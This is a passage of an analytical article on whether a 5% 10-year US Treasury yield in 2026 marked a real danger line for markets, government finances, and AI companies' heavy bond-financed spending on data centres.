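This would take longer than it sounds, because much of the debt that matures each year is short-term bills, which paid less than 5%. The result also depends heavily on growth. GDP in current dollars was 6.56% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. If that growth continued, an interest rate of 5% on all government debt would still be below the growth rate. If growth were only 3%, the average interest rate would already be above it.

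Ed Yardeni saw 5% as a test of how much investors trusted the government's finances. Webull, a trading platform, reported that in August he still considered 4–5% a normal range for the 10-year yield. But the yield had climbed quickly to about 4.75%, and he began to watch whether "bond vigilantes" would drive it to 5%. Bond vigilantes are investors who sell government bonds to force politicians to borrow less. He did not think a bond crisis had begun.

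A 5% yield alone can't show whether the government has failed Yardeni's test, because strong growth can also push the yield that high. When the yield passed 5%, Yardeni attributed it mostly to growth. Growth also raises profits, which helps offset the effect of higher yields on shares. Shares would get no such help if the yield reached 5% because investors distrusted the government.

### The 1990s

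Sharma's critics point out that the 10-year yield was above 5% for almost all of the 1990s, a decade of solid economic growth and very good returns on shares.

He replies that the government's finances were much stronger then. The government ended that decade with a budget surplus, while the deficit is now about 6% of GDP. Debt held by the public has roughly tripled since, to about 100% of GDP. He concludes that higher yields now cost the government more and will squeeze other borrowers sooner.

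The arithmetic partly supports Sharma's argument. An extra percentage point of interest on all the debt costs a third of 1% of GDP a year when debt is a third of GDP, and 1% when debt equals GDP. But he overstates the contrast when he says that interest costs are far higher today. They are about 3.4% of GDP, compared with about 3% in the early 1990s, when the government paid higher rates on a smaller debt. The larger deficit is more worrying, because the government now has to borrow far more each year on top of refinancing what it owes.

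The reply is also an argument against a fixed line at 5%. A debt of 100% of GDP costs more at 4% than a debt of a third of GDP at 10%. If higher yields are dangerous because the debt is large, the danger increases gradually with both the debt and the yield, and it began well before September 2026.

Another of Sharma's arguments depends less on the exact yield. He estimates that federal spending and tax cuts pay for up to half of the apparent exceptional performance of US profits, according to Natale Labia's Daily Maverick column *When do bond yields become too high?* (2026). If high yields forced the government to cut its deficit, companies could lose some of those profits just as their borrowing costs rose. In 2026, though, the government kept running a large deficit.

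### Could a round number matter anyway?

Labia writes that there is "nothing magical about 5%" and that markets do not collapse when a yield goes from 4.99% to 5.01%. On $100 billion of bonds, that difference costs $20 million a year. But he thinks thresholds matter because they change investors' behavior and expectations.

Some investors follow fixed trading rules. A fund might sell Treasuries automatically if the 10-year yield closes above its 2023 peak, which was almost exactly 5%. Its sales would lower prices and push the yield higher, which could trigger other funds' rules. A pension fund might instead have a rule to buy at 5%, because that yield is enough to cover the pensions it has promised. Brettell and colleagues noted that higher yields could attract buyers for all kinds of debt. Whether crossing 5% speeds up a sell-off or stops it depends on which rules are more common.

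Options can have a similar effect. Suppose an insurer buys the right to sell 10-year notes to a bank at the price at which they yield 5%. While the market yield is 4.5%, the insurer can sell the notes for more elsewhere, so the bank will probably never have to buy them. As the yield approaches 5%, the bank becomes more likely to have to buy the notes for more than they are worth. It can protect itself by selling Treasuries in advance, but those sales push the yield up further. If the bank owns the option instead, it hedges by buying Treasuries as their prices fall, and the yield may get stuck near 5%.

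Even without such rules, an investor who considers 5% harmless may sell technology shares if she expects other people to panic. Public warnings from Sharma and Wood made it easier for investors to expect others to panic.

There is little evidence that any of this had a large effect in September. The yield first closed officially above 5% a few days after first crossing that level during trading. The delay could mean that buyers stepped in near 5%, though investors were also waiting for the Federal Reserve's decision on the 16th. The yield rose by about 17 basis points in the seven trading days from 9 to 18 September, and by 23 in the next six. This slightly faster rise is consistent with automatic selling triggered by crossing 5%, but the jump on 23 September followed strong manufacturing data.

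Hindustan Times' *US 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%* (2026) reported on 17 September that bond market volatility remained low, and attributed this to strong growth and expectations of higher rates. Heavy selling by banks and rule-following funds should cause sharper price swings, so the low volatility is evidence against such selling. This evidence covers only the first few days, because the article appeared before the yield's fastest rise.

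Investors had also treated 5% as a danger line for the 30-year yield. The yield rose above 5% on 13 May, and fund managers called this a "danger zone" for shares, according to Briefs' *The 30-Year Treasury Yield Just Became The AI Rally's Biggest Threat* (2026). In a survey of 32 money managers, most named bond yields as the thing most likely to end the rally, but 80% still expected shares to beat other assets.

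By early October the 30-year yield had reached 5.69% and the 10-year 5.34%. Wood, who had warned that shares would fall sharply if the 10-year yield passed 5%, acknowledged that US shares had held up so far. He credited strong profits and AI investment, but thought the risks were growing, according to IANS's *US Bond yields flash warning for equities as AI boom faces key* (2026). Indian shares had fallen for eight straight weeks, partly because of US yields, so his warning about markets worldwide proved more accurate than his warning about the US.

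AI shares fell steeply on 5 November, two weeks after the 10-year yield had dropped back below 5%. The yield was 4.93% at the end of October. High yields may have weakened the market beforehand, but the timing does not suggest that crossing 5% set off the fall in shares.

### What higher yields cost AI companies

Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026, including those in foreign currencies. An interest rate one percentage point higher on that debt would cost Amazon about $1 billion more a year, little more than one day of its capital spending in the September quarter.

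The five hyperscalers had sold $229 billion of bonds by 8 October. An extra percentage point of interest on all of them would cost about $2.3 billion a year. PIMCO cites consensus forecasts that the five largest would spend nearly $690 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027, so the extra interest would be about 0.3% of either year's spending. This overstates the effect of the September rise, because most of the bonds already had fixed rates by then.

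Interest adds up if the companies keep borrowing. Labia cites a Barclays estimate that hyperscalers could raise up to $1 trillion in public debt markets over five years. An extra percentage point of interest on that sum would cost $10 billion a year by the end of that period. That is still small for companies of this size, but some of them have little cash to spare. Amazon's capital spending was already taking 94% of its operating cash flow in June, according to Ehsan, and by September the spending far exceeded the cash flow.

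Higher yields can do more damage by reducing what future profits are worth today. Ehsan points out that many of the profits investors expect from AI are years away. If investors want a return of 8% a year, $100 of profit in ten years is worth about $46 today. If they want 9%, it is worth about $42, a fall of about 9%. A data centre that looked barely worth building at 8% would lose money on paper at 9%. This effect is also gradual, with no sudden drop when the 10-year yield reaches 5%.

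Higher rates are more dangerous for companies with a lot of debt. A hypothetical data-centre company that owes $30 billion at 9%, a little less than the riskier companies were paying in October, pays $2.7 billion a year in interest. If it earns $3 billion before interest, it has $300 million left. At 10%, interest would use up the whole $3 billion. Fixed rates would delay this, but only until the company needed new loans to replace old ones or to build more.

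For such companies, the spread matters more than the Treasury yield. Spreads on Oracle's medium-term bonds widened by 178 basis points in the three months to early December, while the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 25. If Oracle then borrowed $25 billion, the wider spread would add about $445 million to its annual interest costs, and the higher Treasury yield would add about $60 million.

The Straits Times reported in early October that investors were worried about Oracle's debt and project delays, and about how trouble at Oracle could hurt other companies. Investors would still have had those worries if the Treasury yield had been 4.8%.

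### AI borrowing after the yield passed 5%

Sharma expected many large technology companies to be shut out of the bond market, but the biggest, the five hyperscalers, sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week from 29 October. AI companies' worldwide bond sales in November were almost 50% higher than in an average month of 2026.

The hyperscalers probably paused their bond sales in October before selling $67 billion around the start of November. They had sold $229 billion by 8 October, and the two amounts add up to $296 billion, the highest estimate from late November. If these figures cover the same bonds, the companies sold hardly any between 8 and 28 October, just after the yield had peaked, and returned when it was below 5%. This could mean they care more about yields than Bessent's phrase "yield-agnostic" suggests. But companies often avoid selling bonds in the weeks before they publish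 quarterly results, so the pause may have had nothing to do with yields.

Strong sales in November don't prove that the companies were comfortable, either. Goldman's analysts thought some were raising money for 2027 early, and if so, sales could be lower later.

Still, there were plenty of lenders. Insurers and pension funds were turning to the technology companies' debt in mid-November, according to *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026). These investors have payments to make far in the future, so long bonds with high yields suit them. Higher yields can be a reason for them to lend more to AI companies, as long as they trust the borrower.

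Investment plans also showed little sign of shrinking, judging by Meta's financing plans and Goldman's forecast of even heavier bond sales in 2027. But companies had signed many of their contracts long before September and could not easily cancel a half-built data centre, so a few weeks above 5% would be unlikely to change much. Higher yields would be more likely to affect projects companies had not yet started.

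Some construction was behind schedule, but the local opposition and shortages that Yardeni blamed would delay a data centre at any interest rate.

Some weaker borrowers did pull back in November, as banks tightened their terms. This is the closest match to Sharma's prediction. But it happened after AI shares fell, and the lenders were mainly worried about whether these companies would repay them.
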